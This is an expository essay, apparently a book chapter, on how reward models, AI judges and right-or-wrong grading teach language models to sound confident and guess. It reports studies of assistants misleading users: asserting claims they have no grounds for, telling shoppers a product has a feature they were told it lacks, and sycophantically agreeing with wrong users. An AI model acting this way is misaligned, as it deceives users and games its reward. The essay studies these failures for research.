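*The Polite Liar* proposes training raters to penalise unjustified assertions. This could work well if raters know the facts but prefer confident answers, since they would only have to change what they reward. The instruction is much harder to follow if raters use confidence as a stand-in for accuracy. A rater who knows nothing about glass cannot tell whether a confident answer about old windows is unjustified, and one who marks down confident answers anyway will also penalise true ones.

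## How reward models turn a taste for confidence into a training signal

An assistant writes far more answers during training than people could rate, so a reward model trained on human raters' choices scores them. If raters sometimes chose an answer because it sounded sure, the reward model can also learn to give higher scores to answers that sound sure. Training the assistant on those scores can then turn a slight preference among the raters into a strong tendency to sound sure.

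### From choices to scores to answers

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a score r. As Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, explain, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is then

P = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer with a lead of one point wins about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If raters choose A in a share P of its comparisons with B, the lead that fits best is

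r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P))

The assistant then trains to earn high scores, usually with a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as. Without the penalty, it could end up writing strange text that happens to score well. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard objective. It is the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the assistant's probabilities have moved from the original ones. The assistant that does best on this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

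original probability × exp(r / β)

A smaller β makes drift cheaper, so the same lead in score changes the assistant more. Direct preference optimisation aims at the same optimum.

Suppose that raters compare the assured, false answer about flowing glass with the hesitant, true one about uneven panes. With probability d, a rater detects the error and chooses the true answer. Otherwise, the rater judges by tone and chooses the false answer with probability c. The false answer therefore wins with probability (1 − d)c. If d is 0.3 and c is 0.75, it wins 52.5% of the time, and its reward lead is ln(0.525 / 0.475), or about 0.10. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the false answer against the true one by exp(0.10 / 0.1), or about 2.7. An assistant that gave the two answers equally often before training would give the false one 73% of the time afterward.

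The table shows how the result depends on the detection rate in this invented example, with c at 0.75 and β at 0.1 throughout.

| Detection rate d | False answer wins | Its lead in reward | Its odds change by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.41 | 58 |
| 0.3 | 52.5% | 0.10 | 2.7 |
| 1/3 | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 45% | −0.20 | 0.13 |

Raising the detection rate from 0.3 to 0.4 is enough to make the true answer win. The switch happens where (1 − d)c equals one half, so the threshold is

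d = 1 − 1/(2c)

If raters always choose the confident answer when they miss its error, they must catch more than half of all errors for the true answer to win. If they choose it no more than half the time in those cases, catching any errors is enough. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers caught at most about 9% of the false assertive answers. At that rate, the false answer wins whenever raters who miss the error choose it more than about 55% of the time.

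The effect grows in this example even though the reward model matches the raters' preferences exactly. At β = 1, the odds would change only by a factor of about 1.1, the raters' own ratio of 52.5 to 47.5. Lowering β to 0.1 raises that ratio to the tenth power. Real training usually stops before it reaches the formula's optimum, so the odds may change by less than this.

A real reward model must also score answers that no rater has seen, so it has to learn from features that many answers share. Hedges are one such feature, and they are easy to recognise. When two answers are both true and one carries a needless hedge, raters may well choose the one without it. A reward model that learns to penalise hedges from these harmless cases will also penalise the answer about uneven panes.

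### Scores for plain, emphatic and hedged answers

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used an openly available reward model to score answers to questions about capital cities. Each answer was only an opening, such as "I think it's", with no city named, so correctness could not affect the score. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones ("I'm certain it's") 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged openings means that raters would choose the plain one more than 99% of the time.

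Emphasis lowered the score too, so this reward model did not simply reward expressions of certainty. It scored plain statements highest, and these are also the normal style of an encyclopaedia. People seem to take such statements as confident anyway. In a separate experiment, 25 people were willing to rely on plain and emphatic openings nearly 90% of the time, but on hedged ones only about 10%.

However, unfinished sentences are an odd thing to score. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the same reward model and four newer ones on complete answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. They compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X".

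When both versions gave the same wrong answer, the older model preferred the unhedged one 61% to 73% of the time, depending on the dataset, a much weaker preference than the bare openings suggested. The newer models mostly penalised hedging more. Skywork-Llama-8B, the most accurate of the five on a standard benchmark, preferred the unhedged version at least 90% of the time on every dataset and over 99% in mathematics. Since the two versions differ only in the hedge, this is a preference for tone itself. It favours the worse version, because a wrong answer does less harm with a warning attached.

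Fein and colleagues then compared a correct answer with a wrong one. Hedging only the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The table also lists each model's score on RewardBench 2, a general test of whether reward models pick the better answer. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | Lost after correction |
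|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa (older) | 26.4% | 9.4 points | −3.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 69.8% | 30.6 points | −1.5 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 79.8% | 22.6 points | 0.5 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 85.4% | 23.1 points | 1.8 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 89.4% | 27.1 points | 0.8 points |

The older model's accuracy falls the least, but it was low to begin with. Among the other models, those with better benchmark scores do not reliably lose less accuracy. In mathematics, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged correct answer above the unhedged wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

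Reward models respond to stated confidence ratings as well as to wording. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of answers from an earlier version of RewardBench and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each, along with an instruction that asked for a rating from 0 to 10. Given two copies of the same answer, one with a high rating and one with a low rating, the reward models clearly preferred the copy with the high rating, whether the answer was the better or the worse of its original pair. When the worse answer had the high rating and the better answer the low one, the models chose the worse answer much more often than they did without the ratings.

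Leng and colleagues compared assistants before and after preference training. The assistants' stated confidence varied widely from question to question before the training and clustered near the top of the scale afterwards. This is what we would expect if the assistants learned the reward model's preference for confidence, though other parts of the training could have contributed.

### Copied from the labels or added by the reward model

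The bias toward confident answers could come from the raters, in which case a reward model that predicts their ratings well must share it. It could also arise in the reward model, which might turn a weak pattern in the labels into a strong rule. Developers would address bias from the raters by changing how they collect ratings, and bias from the reward model by changing the model or adding examples that contradict the rule.

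Zhou, Hwang and colleagues found only a slight bias against hedging in the datasets behind the reward model they tested. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Raters chose hedged texts about 9% less often than plain ones, but they did not favour emphatic texts. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a bias this small corresponds to a small fraction of a point, while the gap between the plain and hedged openings was 5.89 points. The two figures don't measure the same thing, because a hedge in an ordinary text may be one word among hundreds, while in the test it was the whole answer. Some of the difference may therefore come from the test.

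Bharadwaj and colleagues compared people and reward models more closely by having both judge the same pairs of answers. They had a language model rewrite answers to increase one surface feature at a time, such as length, list formatting or technical jargon. Because any rewriting can introduce other changes, they rewrote the comparison answer as well. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Averaged over five features, having more of the feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's.

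Jargon is the feature closest to an authoritative tone. The four reward models in the study ranked more than half of the jargon pairs differently from the majority of human judges. In the models' training data, when only one answer contained jargon, raters had chosen it 54.4% of the time, which would justify scoring it about 0.18 points higher than the other answer.

This suggests that reward models add to the bias, though perhaps by rewarding the wrong feature. An answer full of technical terms may be preferred in the training data because it is also more detailed or comes from a better assistant. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that jargon influenced people less when it was the only difference between answers, which fits this explanation. They did not test hedges, so the same may not hold for them.

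Preference data also matter. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) took pairs of answers in which people had preferred one, made the preferred answer less assertive and the other more so, and counted how often a previously correct verdict flipped. The verdicts of an earlier Skywork reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B flipped 21.6% of the time. Those of its successor, trained from a model of the same family and size on more and cleaner preference data, flipped 6.3% of the time.

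That successor is the Skywork-Llama-8B that lost 27 points in Fein and colleagues' test. The results are compatible if the model penalizes hedges more than it rewards emphasis. In Zhou, Huang and colleagues' example of an assertive answer, the wrong answer begins with "Undoubtedly" and the right one is a plain statement without a hedge. They also discarded rewritten pairs if a strong AI judge no longer agreed with the original human preference, which may have excluded some of the most misleading pairs.

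Something other than the labels must also contribute, because Fein and colleagues' three Skywork models share a training method but start from different language models, and their losses range from 23 to 31 points. A human comparison on the same hedged answers is still missing. People may penalize "I'm not entirely sure" as much as the reward models do, as Gaertig and Simmons' results for "not sure" would suggest.

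### AI judges and the look of authority

Many developers now use general-purpose language models as judges, either to produce preference data or to score answers during training. These models could detect errors more often than a hurried human rater, because they can generate reasoning before a verdict and may be able to produce the correct answer.

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested three recent models as judges on questions about common misconceptions. In one test, the wrong answer used phrases such as "It is definitively established that" and the right one began with phrases such as "It is possible that". In another, the wrong answer cited invented studies and institutions, while the right one cited none. The table shows how often each judge chose the right answer.

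| Judge | Wrong answer sounds certain | Wrong answer cites invented sources | Invented sources, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 78.8% | 90.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 71.2% | 82.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8% | 51.0% | 74.8% |

Confident phrasing mostly did not sway these judges, even when the competing answer was correct but hedged. Invented citations misled them far more, and with them Gemma did no better than chance. A citation is a claim about evidence as well as a feature of style, so there is some reason for a judge that cannot look it up to give it weight. The last column shows results after Yin and colleagues added a warning about this bias to the judge's instructions.

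Asking a judge to criticise its own verdict afterwards helped less with invented sources. Claude corrected 28 of its 106 mistakes this way, compared with 62 when it had the warning from the start. In a typical failure, its critique correctly identified the citation as fake and the claim as false, but still called the original verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

Assertive wording misleads older and more specialised AI judges more easily. In the experiments by Zhou, Huang and colleagues, it flipped 5.9% of correct verdicts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 35.3% of those by GPT-3.5-Turbo, and 68.4% of those by Prometheus-7B, a small model trained specifically to judge answers. Replacing human raters with an AI judge may therefore reduce or increase the reward for a confident tone, depending on the judge.

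A reward model may also penalise hedges that people would not. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites a study by Lee and colleagues in which language models acting as judges penalised expressions of uncertainty, while people did not. If that holds for the answers developers train on, some of the bias against hedges does not come from people.

### The case that reward models favour the truth

Defenders of preference training can point out that good reward models pick the better answer most of the time. Skywork-Llama-8B scores 89.4% on RewardBench 2, far above chance. On the unaltered pairs used by Zhou, Huang and colleagues, the seven reward models agreed with the human preference 79% to 83% of the time. In Leng and colleagues' experiments, ordinary preference training generally made assistants more accurate, though it also made their stated confidence less reliable. That gain in accuracy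 would be unlikely if the training criterion had no connection to truth.

The argument is sound but incomplete. Truth also affects the reward in the threshold example, where the truthful answer earns the higher reward whenever raters detect enough errors. But an average over many pairs doesn't show what happens when tone favors one answer and truth favors the other. Two of the reward models tested by Zhou, Huang and colleagues had almost the same accuracy on unaltered pairs, 83.0% and 83.1%. Across nine kinds of misleading cue, one reversed 11.4% of its correct verdicts and the other 23.3%.

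*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports that five reward models averaged 52.5% accuracy, barely better than guessing, on pairs in which the better answer has the plainer style. This shows that surface features can cancel out correctness. But style there means length and formatting, so the figure does not measure the effect of a confident tone.

A biased reward model does not always produce a more confident assistant. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama assistant with Skywork-Llama-8B, the reward model that penalised hedges so heavily, and the assistant's expressed confidence did not change. The starting model had already been through post-training, so it may have had few hedges left to remove. Still, this is direct evidence that testing the reward model alone is not enough to predict how the assistant will behave.

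### Attempts to remove the preference

Leng and colleagues propose two remedies for reward models' preference for stated confidence. One is to train the reward model on extra comparisons between copies of the same answer with different confidence scores. The high-confidence copy is marked as better if raters originally chose the answer, and the low-confidence copy is marked as better if they rejected it.

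The other remedy leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward. It removes the confidence rating from the answer, scores what is left and compares that score with a running average of recent rewards. If the score is at or above the average, the reward becomes

score + 0.5 × |score| × (confidence − 0.5)

with confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If the score is below average, the adjustment is subtracted. An answer that scores 2 when the average is 1 thus earns 2.4 if the assistant gave its confidence as 0.9, and 1.6 if it gave 0.1. With an average of 3, these two rewards would be swapped.

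Both methods made stated confidence match accuracy more closely on six sets of questions. Compared with ordinary preference training, the first lowered a Llama model's calibration error on school mathematics by 6.4 points and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points. But neither method checks whether an answer is true; they treat an answer as good if raters chose it or if it earned an above-average score. If raters preferred the story about flowing glass, the first method would teach the reward model to give a higher score when the assistant states that story with high confidence.

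Fein and colleagues' correction needs no retraining. For each answer, a reward model computes a long list of numbers, h, and derives the score from it. The researchers averaged these numbers over hedged answers and over the same answers without the hedge. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p that represents hedging. They then removed that direction before computing the score:

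h′ = h − (p · h) p

This nearly eliminated the loss of accuracy on hedged correct answers (last column of the earlier table on reward models), and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

The correction also showed that the penalty for hedges had been masking useful information in the reward models about correctness. On general-knowledge questions, Skywork-Llama-8B originally preferred the plain version of a correct answer to the hedged version about 99% of the time, whether or not it had ranked the unhedged answers correctly. After the correction, it preferred the plain version 65% of the time when it had ranked them correctly and only 34% of the time when it had not, so it now tended to reward hedges on the questions it had misjudged.

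The drawback of the hedging correction is that some needlessly hedged answers now outscore plain ones. Even on questions the reward models ranked correctly, the hedged version of a correct answer scored higher than the plain one 24% to 45% of the time. An assistant trained on these scores might hedge too much, but Fein and colleagues tested the correction only on the scores and did not train an assistant.

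That step matters because removing one bias can strengthen another. When Lamparth and colleagues added a penalty for long answers to their training, the assistant wrote shorter answers as intended, but it also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. They argue that training had shifted from one superficial way of earning reward to another. The penalty may also have discouraged hedges directly, since they take up words. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for reducing such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out such a shift. They recommend measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in a trained model's answers, alongside its accuracy.

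### When claims come apart from beliefs

In *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished lying from speaking without regard for the truth. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language models trained for user satisfaction. In the main experiment, an assistant advised a shopper who wanted a product with a particular feature. The assistant had information that the cheapest product had the feature, that it lacked the feature, or that left the question open. The shopper could see only the price.

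The table shows how often a Llama model with 8 billion parameters made each kind of claim before and after preference training.

| What the assistant was told | Claims the feature is present | Says it is unknown | Claims the feature is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present, before training | 87.5% | 8.8% | 3.7% |
| Present, after training | 97.8% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Nothing, before training | 20.9% | 62.3% | 16.8% |
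| Nothing, after training | 84.5% | 9.7% | 5.8% |
| Absent, before training | 11.8% | 26.3% | 61.9% |
| Absent, after training | 67.9% | 6.3% | 25.8% |

To find out whether the model had become confused, Liang and colleagues asked it multiple-choice questions about the same facts and treated the probability it gave to an answer as its internal belief. They calculated a "Bullshit Index", which is 1 minus the absolute correlation between these beliefs and the model's claims. The index is near 0 when claims follow beliefs or consistently contradict them, and near 1 when the two are unrelated. Training raised the index by 0.285. According to Liang and colleagues, the model had mainly stopped reporting the facts rather than lost track of them.

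A shopper who sees only the price cannot check a claim about a feature, so the detection rate is close to zero. The threshold formula predicts this result if satisfied shoppers prefer a favourable claim. It is much less clear that they were rewarding a confident tone. Vague qualifiers such as "may help in some cases" also became 26.8% more common in the shopping conversations, which is hard to explain if hedges simply reduced the model's reward.

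The shoppers' wish for good news explains the figures better than a taste for confidence does. If training had rewarded any definite answer, the model should have become more willing to say either that the feature was present or that it was absent when it had no information. Instead, the share of answers claiming that the feature was absent fell from 16.8% to 5.8%, while claims that it was present quadrupled.

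## How right-or-wrong grading pays for confident guesses

A reward model may give a false answer a high score because it sounds right. In reinforcement learning on graded tasks, a grader that has the correct answer would mark the same answer wrong, however expert it sounded. This kind of grading can still teach a model to state things it doesn't know, because it usually gives "I don't know" the same score as a mistake.

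### Why a guess never scores worse

Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students taking an exam. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns none, a guess with probability q of being right earns q points on average. Guessing never scores worse than leaving a blank, and on average it scores better whenever q is above zero. This is true even for a student who isn't overconfident. A student who is asked for someone's birthday, and knows that a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, should still write one down. A search tool doesn't remove the incentive, because the model still gains by guessing when the search fails.

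Embarrassment gives people a reason not to bluff even when the marking scheme doesn't penalize wrong answers. The essay *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* argues that a tiny chance of a better grade isn't worth the near-certainty of looking foolish. A model faces no comparable penalty unless the grader adds one.

To make a model answer only when its chance of being right is above some threshold t, a grader can subtract t / (1 − t) points for each error. The expected score for answering is then

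q − (1 − q) × t / (1 − t)

which is positive exactly when q is greater than t. The table applies this to a model that is 60% sure of its answer.

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score for answering | Expected score for abstaining | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | 0 | Abstain |

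At t = 0.75, for example, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. (The 2025 preprint misprints this penalty as 2, but the version in *Nature* has 3.)

A grader can create the same incentive by giving t points for abstaining and none for an error. *K2-Horizon*'s 0.25 points for abstaining have the same effect as deducting one third of a point for each mistake. With a full-point deduction, the 40% guess about flowing glass would score worse on average than abstaining.

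### What popular benchmarks reward

Developers use benchmark scores to choose data, model designs and training methods, so a benchmark that rewards guessing can lead to models that guess more, even if nobody trains on it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four well-known leaderboards, including tests of graduate-level science, mathematics and programming. Nine of the ten gave essentially no credit for "I don't know".

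The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a 10-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 points, and a fair reply with problems such as factual errors gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer. Some less prominent tests reward admitting ignorance. One includes a question about who probably planted a bomb, where the evidence doesn't show who did and the right answer is that nobody can tell.

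Kalai and colleagues showed the effect of the scoring rule by testing two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They first asked the questions without mentioning the scoring, then told the models that errors carried no penalty and that they should make their best guess.

| Model and instructions | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
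| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When the questions did not mention scoring, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. Once GPT-5-mini was also guessing, its accuracy was slightly higher than o4-mini's. The extra guesses raised its share of right answers by about 6 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by about 56. Fewer than one in ten of those guesses were right, so GPT-5-mini had mostly been abstaining on questions it could not answer.

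Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way to reduce errors. A model answers each question twice, compares its answers and abstains if they disagree. With GPT-5, this removed most of the errors but lowered accuracy from 49% to 42%. When a point was deducted for each error, the average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. Accuracy also fell and the score with a penalty also rose for models from Google, xAI and Anthropic. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject the method.

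They propose stating the scoring rule in each question, so that a model can guess when that is harmless and otherwise abstain. With the rule stated, their method improved scores at every penalty, including zero. At a penalty of zero, however, they used a different version that picked the better of two answers and never abstained, so that result is not evidence about abstention. The models abstained more when the stated penalty was higher, but not enough. Without the method, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, and would have done better by refusing every question.

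These experiments show which models and methods a scoring rule favours, but not how much of today's guessing comes from developers pursuing leaderboard scores. In their summary for OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues say that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations.

### When the grade is also the reward

The connection is more direct when developers train a model on such grades. Suppose a model attempts a question ten times, abstaining five times and guessing five times, and two of the guesses are right. A common form of reinforcement learning compares each attempt's score with the group's average, here 0.2. The right guesses score 0.8 above average, while the wrong guesses and the abstentions score 0.2 below it. Training makes the right guesses more likely and the other attempts less likely, so overall the model learns to guess more and abstain less.

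If all five guesses had been wrong, every attempt would have scored 0 and the model would have learned nothing from the question. Training therefore directly discourages abstaining only on questions that the model sometimes gets right. The model stops abstaining on questions it always gets wrong only if the habit of answering carries over to them.

Some experiments find that models abstain less or give more false answers after such training. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on graded answers makes models abstain less. *TruthRL* reports that ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model slightly more accurate on a question-answering benchmark, but much more prone to hallucinate. Since fine-tuning trains a model to imitate answers and had this effect too, grading is not the only cause.

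By default, *TruthRL* gives right answers +1, abstentions 0 and false answers −1, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. In one comparison, it reduced hallucinations from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised the truthfulness score from 5.3% to 37.2%. With these weights, the truthfulness score is the share of right answers minus the share of false ones. If both pairs of figures come from the same test, the share of right answers rose by about 8 points, so the model did more than replace answers with abstentions.

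### Whether an assured tone follows

Right-or-wrong grading can increase the number of confident falsehoods even though it doesn't penalise words like "probably". If a model already writes like an encyclopaedia, each abstention that training replaces with a wrong guess adds a false statement in the same encyclopaedic tone.

Grading may affect wording more directly by rewarding precision. Kalai and colleagues note that bluffs are often specific, such as "September 30" instead of "Sometime in autumn". If a grader requires an exact date, even a correct season gets no credit. Exact dates and figures can make an answer sound expert, although a model could still hedge with "perhaps September 30".

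These studies support the claim that right-or-wrong grading rewards models for committing to an answer, but none shows that it makes their prose sound more certain, which remains an inference. The SimpleQA figures and *TruthRL* both sort replies into right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, so a hesitant wrong answer counts the same as an assured one. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues say that their analysis concerns the decision about what to say, and they mention hedges, omitted details and clarifying questions as other ways to signal uncertainty.

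### Rewards for stated confidence

Besides refusing or giving a flat answer, a model can answer and say how sure it is, and a grader can score both the answer and the stated confidence. Mehul Damani and colleagues propose this kind of reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025).

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, had a model state a confidence p between 0 and 1 after each answer. It earned 2p − p² if the answer was right and −p² if it was wrong. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected reward is

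q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2pq − p² = q² − (p − q)²

The last term is zero when p equals q, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, its expected reward is 0.36 for stating 0.6, 0.20 for stating 1, and 0 for stating 0. The highest expected reward is q², so the model also gains by finding answers that are more likely to be right.

This training raised accuracy on factual questions only from 34.5% to 35.8%, but it cut calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049. Before training, 88.6% of the errors had a stated confidence above 0.7, and afterwards only 3.9% did. Guo and colleagues also describe using a language model to sort the errors by their reasoning while ignoring stated confidence, so it is not entirely clear how they calculated these shares. The large fall in calibration error doesn't depend on that sorting.

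In a second experiment, they trained a model to write a special marker whenever it was unsure of a fact while reasoning. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer earned −2 without it and 0 with it. Ignoring a further penalty for repeating the marker too often, using the marker raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is below 4/7, or about 57%. Across six sets of questions, the share of wrong answers that came with the marker rose from 38.0% to 58.7%.

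Accuracy also rose, from 17.7% to 28.5%, but this may be due less to better reasoning than to the model learning to put its answer where the grader would find it. The grader looked for the answer on a final line in a fixed format, and the share of replies with that line rose from 58.9% to 99.9%. Dividing accuracy by that share gives about 30% before training and 29% after.

The marker is a kind of hedge, and the model used it more appropriately once the reward depended on it, which is good evidence that grading can teach a model to signal doubt. But a number or marker is easy to separate from the rest of a reply. A model could explain flowing glass in textbook prose and then add "confidence: 0.4". Guo and colleagues did not measure whether the surrounding prose became less assured.

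### Objections to penalising errors

Users sometimes want a guess. A wrong suggestion does little harm to someone trying to remember a film's title, and "I don't know" would be useless to them. Kalai and colleagues accept that the harm an error does depends on the situation. In their example, an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift. A hedged guess would often suit the user better than a flat statement or a refusal. Their three categories do not reward hedged guesses, but the researchers say that benchmarks should eventually account for such wording.

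Any penalty also requires someone to choose a threshold, and no choice is obviously correct. *K2-Horizon*'s rule for factual questions sets it at 25%, *TruthRL*'s default is 50%, and Kalai and colleagues tested values up to 90%. They argue that even an arbitrary threshold is fair if the question states it, just as some school exams tell students how many marks they will lose for a wrong answer. But users rarely state a threshold, so a model could learn to abstain whenever a question mentions a penalty and still guess in ordinary conversation.

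The lack of an answer key is a harder problem. Both error penalties and confidence rewards need a grader that can tell whether an answer is right, which is feasible for a date of birth but not for most advice or long explanations. If two of a biography's fifty claims are false, Kalai and colleagues' framework counts the whole biography as an error, although they acknowledge that degrees of error would be more natural.

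Developers can have another language model grade such answers, but this may bring back reward models' preference for style and bias against hedging. Even in mathematics, according to Kalai and colleagues, model graders sometimes accept long answers that are wrong, which rewards elaborate bluffing. If the answer key itself contains a popular myth, a model is rewarded for repeating it. Careful grading of dates and sums may teach a model to abstain on other subjects too, but the scoring rule does not guarantee that.

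### Current models and how developers grade them

AA-Omniscience, a factual benchmark from the firm Artificial Analysis, has separate scores for knowledge and for guessing. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not get right:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + unanswered)

By this definition, o4-mini has a rate of 97% and GPT-5-mini a rate of 25% on SimpleQA without a stated scoring rule, although their accuracy differs by less than 5 points. A model can have a high rate even if most of its answers are right. For example, a model that gets 80% of questions right and answers the rest wrongly has a rate of 100%.

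The most accurate models are often not the best at avoiding hallucinations. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy on this benchmark but 15th for avoiding hallucinations. *Bigger models are not the way*, a blog post from June 2026, gives hallucination rates of 86% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 48% for Fable 5 and 28% for GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model.

By November, Google had an unreleased model with a far lower hallucination rate. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that the rate was the lowest of any model that got at least 45% of the questions right. The benchmark had been updated since June, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, the result suggests that a model can answer many questions correctly without guessing at most of the rest.

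Developers' own figures are mixed. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model hallucinates markedly less than Sonnet 4.6. But its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a shift towards guessing. On factual questions without outside sources, the model abstained less than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its score, counted as right answers minus wrong answers, was slightly lower. Anthropic replaced version 5.1 in November, as it announced in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

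*Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls* (Blake, 2026) cites company figures in which factual error rates for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra fell from 53.6% to 16.7% on internal tests. A model can make fewer errors by knowing more or by declining to answer more often, and these figures don't show which happened.

Some developers have changed how they evaluate models. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an Anthropic system card from April 2026, the company grades factual answers as correct, incorrect or uncertain. Its main measure is the number correct minus the number incorrect, which is the rule with a one-point penalty for each wrong answer. However, Anthropic might use this measure only to test finished models, not as a reward in training.

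Public information about training rewards is scarcer. *K2-Horizon* gives an exact value for abstaining. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that improvements in alignment (how well the model follows its developers' intentions) extended to "our grading during reinforcement learning". That statement does not say whether the new grading gives any credit for "I don't know".

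## How the reward for confidence relates to sycophancy

A visitor who asks why old window panes are thicker at the bottom gives the assistant no view to agree with, but another might say, "It's because glass flows, I'm certain of it. How long does it take?" An assistant that agrees to please this visitor is sycophantic. Preference-based training can encourage both sycophancy and an authoritative tone because it uses a judge's approval as a substitute for truth. A rater who can't check the physics may approve an answer because it sounds expert or because it agrees with the visitor.

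Unlike an authoritative tone, sycophancy depends on what the particular user believes. If a third visitor blamed uneven manufacture, a sycophantic assistant would agree with that too, and would happen to be right. An assistant that had only learned an authoritative tone would give all three visitors the same answer in the same tone.

### A user who is certain and wrong

In the invented example below, a visitor is sure of a wrong explanation, and the assistant can correct the visitor firmly, agree firmly or agree with hedges. A rater who doesn't know which explanation is true gives 2 points for an assured tone, 3 points for agreeing with the visitor, or both.

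| Reply | Rater rewards tone | Rater rewards agreement | Rater rewards both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No, glassmakers made the panes uneven." | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| "Yes, glass flows downward over the centuries." | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| "I think you may be right that it flows." | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Firm agreement scores highest or ties for highest in every column, so an assistant's firm agreement reveals little about what its raters rewarded. The choice between firm correction and hedged agreement is more informative, because a reward for a firm tone favours the correction and a reward for agreement favours the hedged reply. If raters reward both, the outcome depends on which bonus is larger.

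A model trained with right-or-wrong grading can be expected to correct a visitor who states a myth, with or without hedging, if it knows the answer. If its best guess is the myth, it will agree with the visitor, but it would have given the same answer to someone who had stated no opinion. Next-word prediction can also produce firm agreement, because writers who state a myth usually build on it.

Real assistants give all of these replies and some stranger ones. GPT-4 once correctly named hydrogen as the missing element in sodium bicarbonate, but when the user suggested nitrogen and said they were unsure, it flatly confirmed nitrogen. *PARROT* (2025) reports that when GPT-4 adopted a false claim, its confidence in that claim often rose by more (0.69) than its confidence in the right answer fell (0.51). *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) includes a reply where a model tells a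 doubting user "You are right!", apologises for its supposed error and then repeats its original, correct date for the fall of the Berlin Wall.

### Agreement and authority in preference data

The sodium bicarbonate example comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2024), the founding study of sycophancy in commercial assistants. Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. When users questioned correct answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake 98% of the time.

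To see whether human preferences could explain this, the researchers analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers that Anthropic's raters had compared for helpfulness. GPT-4 labelled how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and politeness. A statistical model estimated how much each feature affected an answer's chance of being preferred when the other features were equal. It predicted 71.3% of the raters' choices on new pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model did.

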